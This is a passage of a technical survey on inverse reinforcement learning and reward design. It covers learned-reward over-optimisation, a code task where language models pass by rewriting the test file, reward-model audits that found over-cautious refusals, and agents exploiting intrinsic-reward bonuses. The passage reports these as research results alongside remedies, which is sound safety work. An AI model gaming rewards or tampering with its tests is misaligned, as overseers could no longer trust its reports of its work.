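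Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can come close to the one an optimal demonstrator would have given, even if nobody is near optimal, provided that the demonstrators' different failings together rule out enough wrong rewards. They also construct cases in which maximum-entropy IRL and a method based on ranking the demonstrators keep a fixed error while their own method has almost none. Experiments on a grid and on fine-tuning a language model agreed with the theory. However, a reward function that gives everything the same reward always stays in the set, so the method needs another rule for choosing within it. The method also depends on accurate limits for how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. If Ben really falls 0.5 short and his limit is lower, the algorithm discards the true reward. Setting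 everybody's limit to 1 would avoid this but exclude nothing.

Some demonstrators are bad only because they are new to the task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers an observer who watches someone learn, such as a viewer discovering which films they like. If the observer knows only that the learner's average loss per choice approaches zero over time, it can identify good actions by predicting that the learner's latest choice is the best one. But with only this knowledge, no algorithm can reliably recover the sizes of the rewards, because a learner who settles on an option worth 10 may behave identically whether the alternative is worth 9 or 1.

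If the learner chooses by the Boltzmann rule and their reward estimates converge on the true values, the observer can estimate the rewards from how often the learner has taken each action. Suppose the true difference between two actions' rewards is 1.39, η = 1, and the learner picks evenly for 100 choices, then picks the better action 80 per cent of the time. After 1,000 choices, the better action's overall share is 77 per cent, which gives an estimated difference of 1.21. After 10,000, the share is 79.7 per cent, which gives 1.37. The method needs a long record of one person's choices and a known η, and it does not work for people whose false beliefs persist.

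For those people, an algorithm can try to infer beliefs and preferences jointly. The driver who avoids the bridge shows why choices alone aren't enough. If q is the driver's estimate of the probability of a jam and d is their dislike of the bridge in minutes, the detour shows only that 30q + d is at least 10. A belief of one in two with no dislike fits, and so does a belief of one in ten with a dislike of 7. The analyst could ask the driver how often the bridge is jammed, or tell them that it is clear today and see which way they go. The analyst could also learn people's beliefs from tasks where the reward is known. Schwarzer and colleagues describe work in which Reddy and colleagues did this, inferring from people's actions how they thought the controls worked. Hong and colleagues report that explicitly learning such beliefs made the inferred rewards more accurate.

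Simulations cannot show how far real people depart from these models. Most researchers use simulations anyway because, as Chan and colleagues point out, there is no independent record of a real person's reward function to check an answer against. For some tasks, researchers could create such a record by paying people by the point to play unfamiliar games. They could then infer a reward from the play without using the scores, and use it to train agents for other games with the same payoffs. If better models of the players' errors steadily raised the agents' scores, and the agents outscored both the players and programs that imitate them, Hong and colleagues' optimism would be justified for tasks of that kind. If models that predicted the players equally well led to very different scores, Skalse and Abate's worst cases would be a practical problem as well as a theoretical one.

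Neither result would answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because the experimenter chooses the goal in such games. A city plan has no payoff table, and even if residents voted on the finished plan, someone would still have to decide which of their judgements were mistakes.

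## Does an inferred reward stay accurate when an agent optimises it?

Even when the model of the demonstrator is correct, an inferred reward can explain every demonstration and still mislead an agent that trains on it. The algorithm fits the reward to the behaviour in its data, but the agent then looks for whatever behaviour scores highest, which may be something neither the agent nor the demonstrator has done before.

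Take a discriminator that tells a language model's responses from a demonstrator's. Suppose the model's responses average 300 tokens and the demonstrator's average 500, both in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100, and they differ in no other way. If D is the probability that a response of x tokens came from the demonstrator, the best possible discriminator gives

ln(D / (1 − D)) = 0.02 × (x − 400)

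The classifier gives a 300-token response a D of 0.12, a 500-token response 0.88, and a 1,000-token response more than 0.9999. These values are correct for a classifier, because any 1,000-token response that did occur would more likely have come from the demonstrator than from the model. But D fails as a reward, because the model gets a higher reward for writing twice as much as the demonstrator than for matching the demonstrator's length.

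Refitting the discriminator corrects this. Once the model's responses average 700 tokens, a discriminator fitted to the new responses gives −0.02 × (x − 600) instead, so shorter responses get a higher reward.

Past some point, raising a learned reward lowers the quality it is meant to measure. This over-optimisation can happen without any training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that reward hacking is inevitable in its model of systems that generate several responses and use an imperfect reward to choose among them. It proposes tuning how heavily the choice relies on the reward.

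### A reward made from eight features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) reports over-optimisation of a reward simple enough to inspect. Developers usually fine-tune a model to reproduce demonstrations token by token, which yields no explicit reward. The paper's method, PARED, infers a reward from the demonstrations.

GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations by answering 2,000 prompts twice, once for an adult and once for a child. PARED reduces each response to eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, the shares of five topics, and the length. For each audience, a logistic discriminator takes a weighted sum of 44 terms (the eight numbers, their squares and their pairwise products) and converts it into a probability, D. The reward is ln D. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the same demonstrations,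 then trained it with this reward and a penalty for moving far from the fine-tuned model.

With the discriminator frozen, the mean length of the model's responses rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The weights on length and squared length were positive for both audiences. By the end, a random demonstration outscored a random model response only about 8 per cent of the time, even though the reward was meant to measure resemblance to the demonstrations. When the researchers refitted the discriminator to recent responses throughout training, mean length stayed near 648 tokens and demonstrations outscored responses 54 per cent of the time, close to chance.

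Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared each trained model's responses with the original Qwen model's. It judged every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts differed. The win rates leave out ties.

| Training after fine-tuning on the demonstrations | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| None | 79.0% |
| Inferred reward, frozen | 58.1% |
| Inferred reward, refitted | 85.8% |
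| Inferred reward without length, frozen | 83.7% |
| Inferred reward without length, refitted | 84.6% |
| Average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% |

Training on the frozen reward undid most of the gains from fine-tuning. The model trained on the refitted reward beat the one trained on the frozen reward 84.2 per cent of the time. But when the reward excluded length, freezing the discriminator did almost no harm. Someone who knew in advance that length was exploitable could have removed it from the reward instead of refitting, so refitting should matter most for shortcuts nobody anticipated.

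Freezing the reward also did less damage when training began from the original model instead of the fine-tuned one. Output length did not grow out of control, and the win rates were 67.0 per cent with the frozen reward and 72.1 per cent with the refitted one. This may be because the fine-tuned model's outputs already resembled the demonstrations so closely that the discriminator had few real differences to fit.

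It is less clear how far the 85.8 per cent supports the inferred reward. Wiliński and colleagues warn that their single judge may favour certain styles or lengths. The demonstrator was a language model, so the study did not test imitation of humans, despite its title. Judged quality also rose while the distance between the model's responses and the demonstrations, measured across all eight features, tripled from 0.0075 to 0.0236, so closer imitation overall does not explain the improvement. On a second model, Gemma 3 4B, rewarding the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores gave a win rate of 75.9 per cent, against 61.8 per cent for the inferred reward.

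A discriminator can also learn to recognise who wrote a text instead of what makes it good. In one test, GPT-5.1's demonstrations outscored responses from GPT-OSS-20B about 88 per cent of the time. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, one with the instructions for demonstrations and one without, the figure fell to 68 per cent. The reward's choice from 16 GPT-OSS-20B responses beat a random one in only 58 per cent of the decided comparisons. In 2024, Sun and van der Schaar had tried to avoid this problem by contrasting a model's outputs before and after fine-tuning, so that versions of the same model wrote both sets.

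### Inferred rewards for reasoning

Mathematics problems have checkable answers, which makes it easier to test whether an inferred reward is accurate. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) infers a reward for every token of a solution, using four worked solutions to each problem by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Like PARED, it alternates between updating the reward and training the model.

To limit reward hacking, Wu and colleagues fit the reward using its average over a solution instead of its total, presumably because a total can grow with length. They also count the model's own correct solutions as expert examples and use only its failures as examples of what to avoid, which made training more stable. They then add the inferred reward, with a weight of 0.05 or 0.1, to a reward for correct answers with a weight of 1. With Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 41.6 per cent,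 compared with 38.4 per cent for the correctness reward alone.

Wu and colleagues then froze the finished reward and trained a fresh copy of the base model on it, with no reward for correct answers. On three benchmarks, the new model did about as well as one trained on correctness. So a frozen inferred reward does not always fail. But this one had an advantage over PARED's because correctness checks had shaped it and its training data already included mistakes typical of the same base model.

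### Multiplying by an outside check

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, give the outside check a larger role. Their method, VARL, is for tasks where a program can verify the result but the result is not all that matters. The reward is

(1 if the response passes the check, otherwise 0) × D

where D comes from a discriminator that the researchers keep refitting. In bug fixing, for example, a model trained only to pass tests tends to rewrite the whole program. VARL raised the share of bugs fixed from 50 to 65 per cent while keeping edits about as small as human ones. A model trained on the discriminator alone made small edits too, but fixed hardly any more bugs than before. Examples of good patches evidently convey their size more easily than their correctness.

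The most relevant experiment uses Countdown-Code, in which a model must combine a few integers to reach a target number. The model returns both its solution and the file of tests that will check it, so it can pass by rewriting the tests. Damani and colleagues scored the solutions separately against the original tests. They also included tampering in 10 per cent of the demonstrations.

VARL raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 per cent, with a tampering rate of about 1 per cent. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on the demonstrations and then trained it on the check alone, it tampered more than 96 per cent of the time. Adding a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model did not prevent this at either of the two strengths they tried. They suggest this is because the penalty works token by token, and a response with altered tests can share most of its tokens with an honest one.

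Multiplication matters here. Suppose the discriminator gives tampered responses a D of 0.02 and honest ones 0.5, and an honest attempt succeeds one time in five.

| | Check × D | Check + D |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt, on average | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Tampering | 0.02 | 1.02 |

With the product, an honest attempt earns five times as much reward as tampering, but with the sum, tampering earns more until the model gets good at the arithmetic. Damani and colleagues found that choosing between the product and the sum made little difference in bug fixing but a large one in Countdown-Code.

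During training, tampering briefly rose around step 30 and then fell back to nearly zero, probably because it became more common in the model's responses than in the demonstrations, so the discriminator began to treat it as a sign that the model had written the response. If 90 per cent of the model's passing responses and 10 per cent of the demonstrations involve tampering, a perfect discriminator gives a tampered response a D of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1. If the model tampers in only 10 per cent of its responses, D is 0.5, the same as for an honest response. The protection therefore depends on most of the demonstrations being honest. Access to the test file, where tampering is easy to see, also helped the discriminator.

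A discriminator can still rely on the wrong features after refitting. In a story-writing task, a discriminator given the full stories relied heavily on their length. As the model adapted and the discriminator was refitted in response, story length swung back and forth and the reward for quality got worse. Training was steadier when the discriminator was given short summaries of plot, style and tone instead. As with PARED, the result depended largely on the choice of features.

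### Recovering the reward from a trained model

Inverse reinforcement learning can also help after training, when developers want to know what a model has learned to do for reward. Many language models train on a *reward model*, a network fitted to people's judgements of which response is better, and nobody can easily read off what such a network rewards. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, reconstruct the reward from the model's behaviour before and after training. They assume that training makes each response more common in proportion to the exponential of its reward, so that, up to scale,

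reward = ln(probability after training / probability before) + a constant for the prompt

If training made hedged answers four times as common and left direct ones as common as before, the hedged ones must have earned ln 4, or about 1.39, more reward than the direct ones. There are too many possible responses to list, so IR³ trains a network to compare samples instead. The network receives one response from the trained model and four from the original, and learns to give the trained model's response the highest score.

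To test the method, Beigi and colleagues trained models on five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and the real rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. They also trained the original model again with the same settings, using the reconstructed reward. GPT-4 preferred the new model's responses to the first trained model's 46 to 49 per cent of the time, so it rated the two about equally. The reconstruction therefore withstood about as much optimisation as had produced its data, but this test doesn't show what would happen with more.

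IR³ next breaks the reconstructed reward into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each response by a few active features out of many. It then flags the features that add an unusually large amount to the reward of responses already known to exploit it. For a model that had learned to write long responses, it flagged 22 features, including needless caveats, restatement and padding with lists. In a model that had become too cautious, penalising flagged features during further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent without reducing appropriate refusals.

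Beigi and colleagues need 100 to 500 labelled examples of the exploit, so someone must already know what it looks like. They also acknowledge that many rewards could explain the same change in behaviour. Such an audit can flag a suspicious feature without proving that the original reward contained it.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

The corrections so far rely on watching what an agent does with a reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) tries to prevent the damage beforehand by not taking the reward literally. It treats the reward a designer has written as evidence about the true one, and interprets it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

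Alice, an engineer, wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably on dirt paths rather than grass. She tests her reward on maps with dirt, grass and a target, and it works. The robot then encounters lava, which she never considered. Her reward doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that takes it literally will drive through the lava.

Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Let w be the true weights on the features, w̃ the weights that Alice wrote, and φ̃ the feature totals that a robot following w̃ collects on average in the training environment. The true return of that behaviour is then w · φ̃, and

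P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(η w · φ̃)

Here the rationality parameter η measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this round:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(η w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward that Alice could have written. Since the training maps contain no lava, the lava total is 0 whatever she writes. The weight on lava is therefore always multiplied by 0, so its posterior is the same as its prior, although Alice's reward gives a good deal of information about the weight on grass.

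Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use an approximation that connects this to ordinary IRL. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward, then infers a reward as if it had seen η demonstrations of that behaviour.

### The cautious planner and its cost

Uncertainty about the reward for lava helps only if the planner uses it. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and the weight on a lava cell is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. A short route to the target takes 4 steps, one of them on lava, and a detour around the lava takes 8.

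| Weight on lava | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| 10 | 6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average return drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the route whose worst-case return is highest:

route = the ξ that maximises the minimum of w · φ(ξ) over the sampled w

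where φ(ξ) lists the feature totals along the route. This robot takes the detour. It would take the same detour if the unfamiliar cell held a pot of gold worth 10, and so give up 14 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a pot of gold to make this point, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to reducing the cost.

The worst case also depends on the reference point, which is the behaviour that scores 0. If an engineer shifted the features so that standing still always scored 0, the robot would move only when moving was better under every sampled reward. Of the reference points the researchers tried, typical behaviour in the training environment worked best. With that reference point, the robot falls back on its typical training behaviour when the sampled rewards disagree.

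The same method can prevent some reward hacking. In another test, two sensors agreed about the terrain in training, but the new map contained cells that one sensor read as the target and the other as grass. Alice's reward happened to rely on a sensor that misread these cells. Under the posterior, both sensors were equally likely to be the one she meant, so the cautious robot went to a target on which they agreed.

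In tests where both the robot and the designers were simulated, the robot reliably avoided lava when its features included an indicator for each kind of terrain. It still did so when terrain appeared only as 50 noisy sensor readings, though every method did worse when a classifier first had to label the cells. The method also needs a candidate reward close to the true one. If the features record only the amounts of red, green and blue in each cell, there may be no weights that express what Alice wants.

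*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a related approach without a designer model. It trains a policy against the set of rewards that correlate strongly enough with the true one.

### Getting more information from people

Collecting more evidence from the designer can reduce the uncertainty. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each training environment, which avoids the usual cycle in which a change that fixes one environment breaks another. The algorithm multiplies the probabilities of the separate rewards to get a posterior for the single reward underlying them all.

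In studies with 30 people designing rewards for grid worlds and 60 for a simulated robot arm, designing a reward separately for each environment took 51.4 per cent less time on average than designing one jointly for all of them. In environments held out for testing, the gap between the return achieved and the best possible return was also 69.8 per cent smaller. In a follow-up on grid worlds with five kinds of terrain, separate design helped most when each environment contained three or four of them. With two, the trade-offs were easy with either method, and with all five, each separate problem was as complicated as the joint one.

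Ratner and colleagues showed participants the desired path, whereas a real designer has to decide what good behaviour is. Their robot also planned with the average of the posterior, so it would still take Alice's short route through the lava. Separate rewards give better estimates for terrain that appears somewhere in training, but provide no information about terrain that doesn't.

A robot can also ask about the parts of a task that demonstrations leave unclear. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup. The algorithm, ASQ, measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with the variation expected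 from simulated demonstrators who attend to the feature or ignore it. The robot then explains in plain language which feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that address it.

ASQ gives each feature its own rationality parameter. After the robot asks about the laptop, ASQ relies on the new demonstrations to estimate the reward weight on the laptop feature and on the old ones to estimate the other weights.

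Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Merker and colleagues measured the change in the true return of the trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest, on a scale where 1 is the full range.

| What the person received before giving new demonstrations | Change in return |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| A display of the robot's current behaviour | −0.016 |
| An explanation naming the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

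The explanations alone did not produce this gain. Without the separate rationality parameters, the change after an explanation was −0.017. When the researchers applied those parameters in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Asking may therefore help mainly because the algorithm can then account for what the person was attending to. Participants did not find the work any easier, and as many preferred watching the robot's behaviour as preferred the explanation. The study also supplied the right feature to ask about every time, which a deployed robot might not have.

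### Which remedy would survive stronger optimisation?

| Remedy | What corrects the reward | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting (PARED) | The agent's latest behaviour | The discriminator follows a superficial feature, or lacks the one that matters |
| Outside check (VARL) | A test of the result | The agent finds behaviour that passes the test and resembles the demonstrations |
| Uncertainty (inverse reward design) | Doubt about whatever training left out | The agent avoids good things too, or no candidate reward is close to the true one |
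| Asking (ASQ) | New demonstrations | The gap concerns something that is not on the robot's list of features |

Refitting corrects the reward only after the agent has begun to exploit it, as in VARL's burst of tampering around step 30. That is acceptable for a language model in training, because developers can discard its bad responses, but a robot approaching lava has to be cautious or ask a question first. The remedies can be combined. For example, inverse reward design could in principle treat PARED's discriminator like Alice's reward, taking it as evidence about responses of ordinary length but as little evidence about very long ones.

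These experiments mostly used one amount of training for each method. A stronger test would start every method from the same demonstrations, then optimise the reward harder through longer training, a weaker penalty for leaving the starting point, and larger models. It would score the results with a measure that no part of the training uses, such as the original tests in Countdown-Code or ratings by people. It would also include a planted exploit unknown to the method's designers, since length was already a familiar shortcut before PARED.

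With a frozen reward, the independent score should rise at first and then fall. A remedy works if, in repeated runs, the score stays up well past the point where it fell with the frozen reward, and ends close to what training on the independent measure itself would achieve. The second condition is needed because an agent too cautious to do anything would never over-optimise. If the remedy only delays the fall, developers can train for longer but would still need to know when to stop.

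## Do intrinsic rewards leave the intended task intact?

With an intrinsic reward, the designer adds to a reward that already scores the task correctly. The addition can do harm in three ways. It can change which policy is optimal, so that even an agent that learns perfectly neglects the task. It can reward something other than exploration, so that the agent collects a large bonus but learns little about its environment. Or it can prevent the agent from learning the optimal policy, even though that policy still solves the task. A designer can't tell from a low score after training which of these happened, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

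### When collecting the bonus beats finishing the task

In DoorKey, a grid task, an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Forbes and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, plus a bonus of β/n for the nth step it spent on the same cell in an episode. An agent next to the goal can enter it immediately or first spend a step turning on the spot. Waiting delays the goal, which reduces the discounted reward for reaching it by 1 − γ, but earns a bonus of β/(n + 1) if the agent has already spent n steps on that cell.

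With γ = 0.995 and β = 0.025, each wait loses the agent 0.005 through discounting. The first three waits earn bonuses of about 0.013, 0.008 and 0.006, so the optimal policy is now to wait before going in. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.005, a wait loses 0.01 and earns at most 0.0025, so the agent should go straight in.

The trained agents behaved accordingly. They took 35.9 steps per episode with no bonus, 37.3 with the small bonus and 62.0 with the large one. But at γ = 0.995, an agent with no bonus never learned to reach the goal, so the bonus that slowed the agent was also necessary for learning the task.

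Lingering in a cell stops earning the agent intrinsic reward once the cell becomes familiar, but random events can stay surprising forever. Burda and colleagues tested the effect of such events by building the "noisy television" that critics of curiosity had long imagined. Their agent started in a nine-room maze, in the room farthest from the goal, and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents trained on that reward alone never reached the goal. With a bonus for prediction error, they typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically.

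Even a perfect model cannot predict a random channel, so the prediction error never goes away. If watching earns 0.01 per step after weighting, then with γ = 0.99 watching forever returns 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, as much as reaching the goal immediately. The goal is many steps away, so its reward is discounted, and a smaller reward for watching would be enough to keep the agent there. Some agents did reach the goal consistently after long training, though, so the channel may have hurt performance in this maze partly by slowing learning rather than by changing the optimal policy.

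The Intrinsic Curiosity Module was supposed to avoid such traps by ignoring whatever the agent cannot affect. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) point out in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* that this fails when the agent holds the TV's remote control. Burda and colleagues built the maze because they had not seen the problem in the games they tried. Forbes and colleagues mention that a version of it arose naturally when the programmer Peter Whidden was training an agent to play Pokémon.

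In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested several exploration bonuses with one learning algorithm, Rainbow, and compared them with ε-greedy exploration, which takes a random action now and then. The bonuses greatly improved scores on Montezuma's Revenge. Pseudo-counts and random network distillation (RND) both averaged close to 5,000 points, so RND, the newer method, had no advantage on this game.

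On six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, no bonus did visibly better than random actions, and on Gravitar random actions did clearly better. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised some scores and lowered others by about as much. The poor results don't seem to come from the usual practice of tuning bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, since tuning two of them on five other games didn't change the overall result. Training five times as long on the hard games didn't change it either. We can't tell from scores alone whether a bonus changed which policy is optimal or slowed learning, but the scores do show that success on Montezuma's Revenge is weak evidence of how a bonus will do on any other game.

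### Rewarding progress instead of surprise

Schmidhuber's answer to the noisy television, in 1991, was to reward an agent for errors that shrink. The difficulty has been measuring the shrinkage. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, do it with two networks. One predicts the next observation. The other, g, predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is

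r_int = g(observation, action) − ln(current squared error)

where g estimates the logarithm of the earlier error. If the earlier version typically had a squared error of 0.4 and the current one has 0.2, the reward is ln 2, about 0.69. Television static still earns nothing on average.

Saving the old network and comparing the two directly would be simpler, but Hou and colleagues show that this comparison can be negative even when the model has learned something, because the old version may have done well on that observation by chance. Using the expected error removes this problem. They prove that, under their assumptions about the noise, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

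They tested it on MountainCar, a task with a car in a valley. They altered the task so that one action freezes the car and shows the agent random numbers. The table gives the share of possible situations the agent visited.

| Bonus | Without the noisy action | With the noisy action |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (Hou and colleagues) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
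| Distance from earlier observations | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error in features the agent affects | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress lost the least performance to noise, but three of the four alternatives did better in the clean version. Its lead over model disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain because each method had five runs and the results varied widely between runs.

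Results on Atari games were similar. When Space Invaders was given two extra buttons that had no effect on the game but replaced the screen with a random photograph, the learning-progress agent's score fell by 3.9 per cent. The method that scored best on the unaltered game scored zero under this change. Learning progress is therefore a sensible choice where a designer expects noise, but other methods can score higher where there is none. The learning-progress reward also fades once the model stops improving, so the task's own reward then determines what the agent does.

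### An agent that skips the one informative action

Noise can mislead an agent even if it never interferes with a task. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) leave out the task and ask whether the policy that maximises an intrinsic reward explores well.

They need a definition of exploration for this, and they define it by comparing the records of actions and observations that policies produce. One policy explores at least as well as another if its record is enough to reproduce the records the other would have produced, using random numbers where necessary. The same procedure must work in every environment the agent might be in.

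Their example is a machine with an alarm that may go off once, at a time the agent can't predict, or never. The agent's first action permanently selects one of two modes. *Inspection* reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns the display off. *Play* keeps the display on, showing a digit that the agent picks and a colour chosen by a fair coin flip. The agent already knows how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from watching it. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

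An agent that inspected can produce everything a playing agent would have seen by copying out the alarm signals and flipping coins for the colours. Someone with only the playing agent's record has to guess the answer that inspection would have given, because the alarm may still be about to ring even after a million silent steps. If a policy inspects with probability s, the best possible reconstruction of that answer has a worst-case error of (1 − s)/2, which is 0 for an agent that always inspects and ½ for one that never does.

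This version of the reward for rare observations gives the agent 1/√(N + 1) for a label it has already seen N times. There are four possible labels. With the display off, nearly every observation is the label 0, and the agent can earn at most about 16 over 64 steps. With the display on, half the observations are spread over other labels, and the total is about 23. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises this reward over a horizon of 64 steps or more skips inspection.

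A reward for surprise does the same. In either mode, the first observation is one of four equally likely labels, which gives 2 bits of surprise. After that, each coin-flip colour adds another bit, however well the agent understands the display, while a dark display adds nothing. Empowerment fails for a different reason, which is that a live display lets the agent choose which digit appears. This counts as 1 bit of control, which the agent loses by inspecting. In a separate small environment, the best policies under the "Diversity Is All You Need" reward take the informative action at most half the time.

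Rewards based on the agent's beliefs do better. Information gain favours inspection at every finite horizon and at every discount factor below 1. So does *Brier gain*, which adds up the squared changes in the probabilities the agent assigns to the possible worlds. But over an infinite horizon without discounting, inspecting and playing earn the same expected total under either reward. The agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the alarm, and a playing agent removes nearly all of it on average by listening for long enough. Inspection only gets the information sooner. A small and shrinking chance of a very late alarm remains, which has almost no effect on the average but still affects the worst case.

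Other belief-based rewards also favour inspection but fail in other cases. Suppose four unknown bits define 16 equally likely worlds. An agent can either learn all four bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth.

| Reward for each change in beliefs | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Sum of squared changes (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
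| Sum of absolute changes | 1.88 | 3 |

The last reward gives the agent 1 each time it halves the list of possible worlds, so the agent gets more reward by learning slowly, even though it ends up knowing less.

Viteri and colleagues prove that undiscounted information gain and Brier gain always rank a better explorer higher if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a positive probability. With infinitely many worlds, as in the alarm example, the guarantee needs further conditions. They also construct a score that works for any set of worlds. It adds up the errors in reproducing what other policies would have seen, but no general algorithm can compute it. In a small study with 22 sets of worlds, a finite version beat Brier gain in 18 and lost in 2, but there were no wins in an earlier benchmark of theirs.

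These results apply only to policies that maximise the reward exactly, and nobody trained an agent on the alarm. The environment is also extreme because a single early choice is irreversible. Agents that could return later and inspect would lose less. Still, the example shows that an agent can have a high novelty or surprise score without having learned much about its environment, contrary to a common assumption.

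### A capped reward and an agent that never learned

One way to limit the damage is to cap the bonus so that the agent cannot earn more from it than from the task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested this with a *homeostatic* reward, which works like hunger. The agent has needs that grow over time and earns a reward for relieving them.

There are three needs in his version, to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each starts at 0.5 and grows by a small amount per step, up to a limit of 1. A new view lowers the first by 0.1, and picking up an object or opening a door lowers the corresponding need by 1, or to 0 if it was less than that. The overall *drive* is

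D = (need to explore)² + (need to grasp)² + (need to open)²

and the reward for a step is the drop in drive, D_t − D_{t+1}. Over an episode of T steps, the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Since D can't be negative, the total is at most D₀ = 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. With discounting, the sum becomes

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2) D_{T−1}) − γ^(T−1) D_T

and every term after D₀ is subtracted, so the cap still holds. Readers may recognise the cancellation. The reward is nearly potential shaping with Φ = −D, apart from a missing γ and the missing correction at the end of the episode.

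Metoyer then gave the agent a way to tamper. He made one of the seven buttons in DoorKey, which normally does nothing, reset all three needs to 0. The cap still applies, because a reset only sets D to 0. He trained agents with and without the working button, at two rates of need growth, using two variants of a standard algorithm called PPO.

Without the reset, 71 of 80 runs solved DoorKey, compared with 2 of 80 with it. On a second task, KeyCorridor, the figures were 20 of 20 without the reset and 0 of 20 with it.

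### Why solving was still the best policy

An agent that presses the button and ignores the task can earn at most 0.75. An agent that presses it once and then walks to the goal gets the same relief plus the task reward, which is 1 minus a small deduction for time. For a typical 17-step solution, the task reward is about 0.83 after discounting, so the total is nearly 1.6, minus a little for needs that grow back on the way.

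Metoyer checked this by replaying the shortest solutions on 200 random layouts of each task. In the settings with a reset button, pressing it once or twice and then solving the task returned at least 1.46 on every layout, while the trained agents' policies returned about 0.7. Although he ran the check after the experiments, and it covers an agent that sees the whole grid rather than the 7 by 7 patch the trained agents see, the gap in returns is wide.

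So the reward did not require the agent to abandon the task. There is also little sign that the agents learned to tamper, since their choices were almost random, and in two of the four settings they pressed the reset less often than an agent picking buttons at random would. They still collected 93 to 96 per cent of the cap, because an occasional press is enough to keep the needs low.

Metoyer's explanation is that a nearly random agent already earns most of the available bonus, so the bonus doesn't push it towards the goal, and the frequent small bonuses outweigh the rare reward for reaching it. He hasn't tested this, but it fits the training logs, in which all but one of the 80 runs stumbled on the goal at least once. Of the 77 that then failed, only 7 had begun to learn the task before losing it.

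Charging for the button fixed the problem. Each row of the table is 20 runs at the slower rate of need growth.

| Price per press | Runs that solved DoorKey | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0% |
| No reset button | 20 | – |

In a simplified grid where Metoyer could compute the optimal policy, that policy stopped pressing the button at a penalty of about 0.011. This is between the penalty that failed and the one that worked, although he tried no values in between. At 0.1 every run solved the task, but learning took longer than without the button. In seven of the runs the agent still pressed it at least once per episode.

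Metoyer hadn't expected this. He wrote down his predictions before each round of experiments, and for a price of 0.1 he predicted that the agents would keep pressing and that only 3 of 20 would solve the task. Of his 23 hypotheses, 9 failed. Several concerned farming, which in DoorKey meant dropping the key and picking it up again for the relief. His formula for how many agents would farm predicted at most 2 in 10 after γ was lowered to 0.95, but there were still 7.

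He also hypothesized that agents start farming because they haven't yet found the goal, but when he started them in the goal's room early in training, 10 of 20 farmed, compared with 9 of 20 normally. He expected farming in KeyCorridor too, but saw none that lasted. Needs that grow back did not make agents learn faster than needs satisfied only once. The two main results are solid for these tasks and this algorithm, but the failed hypotheses show that no one can yet predict well when a bonus will derail learning.

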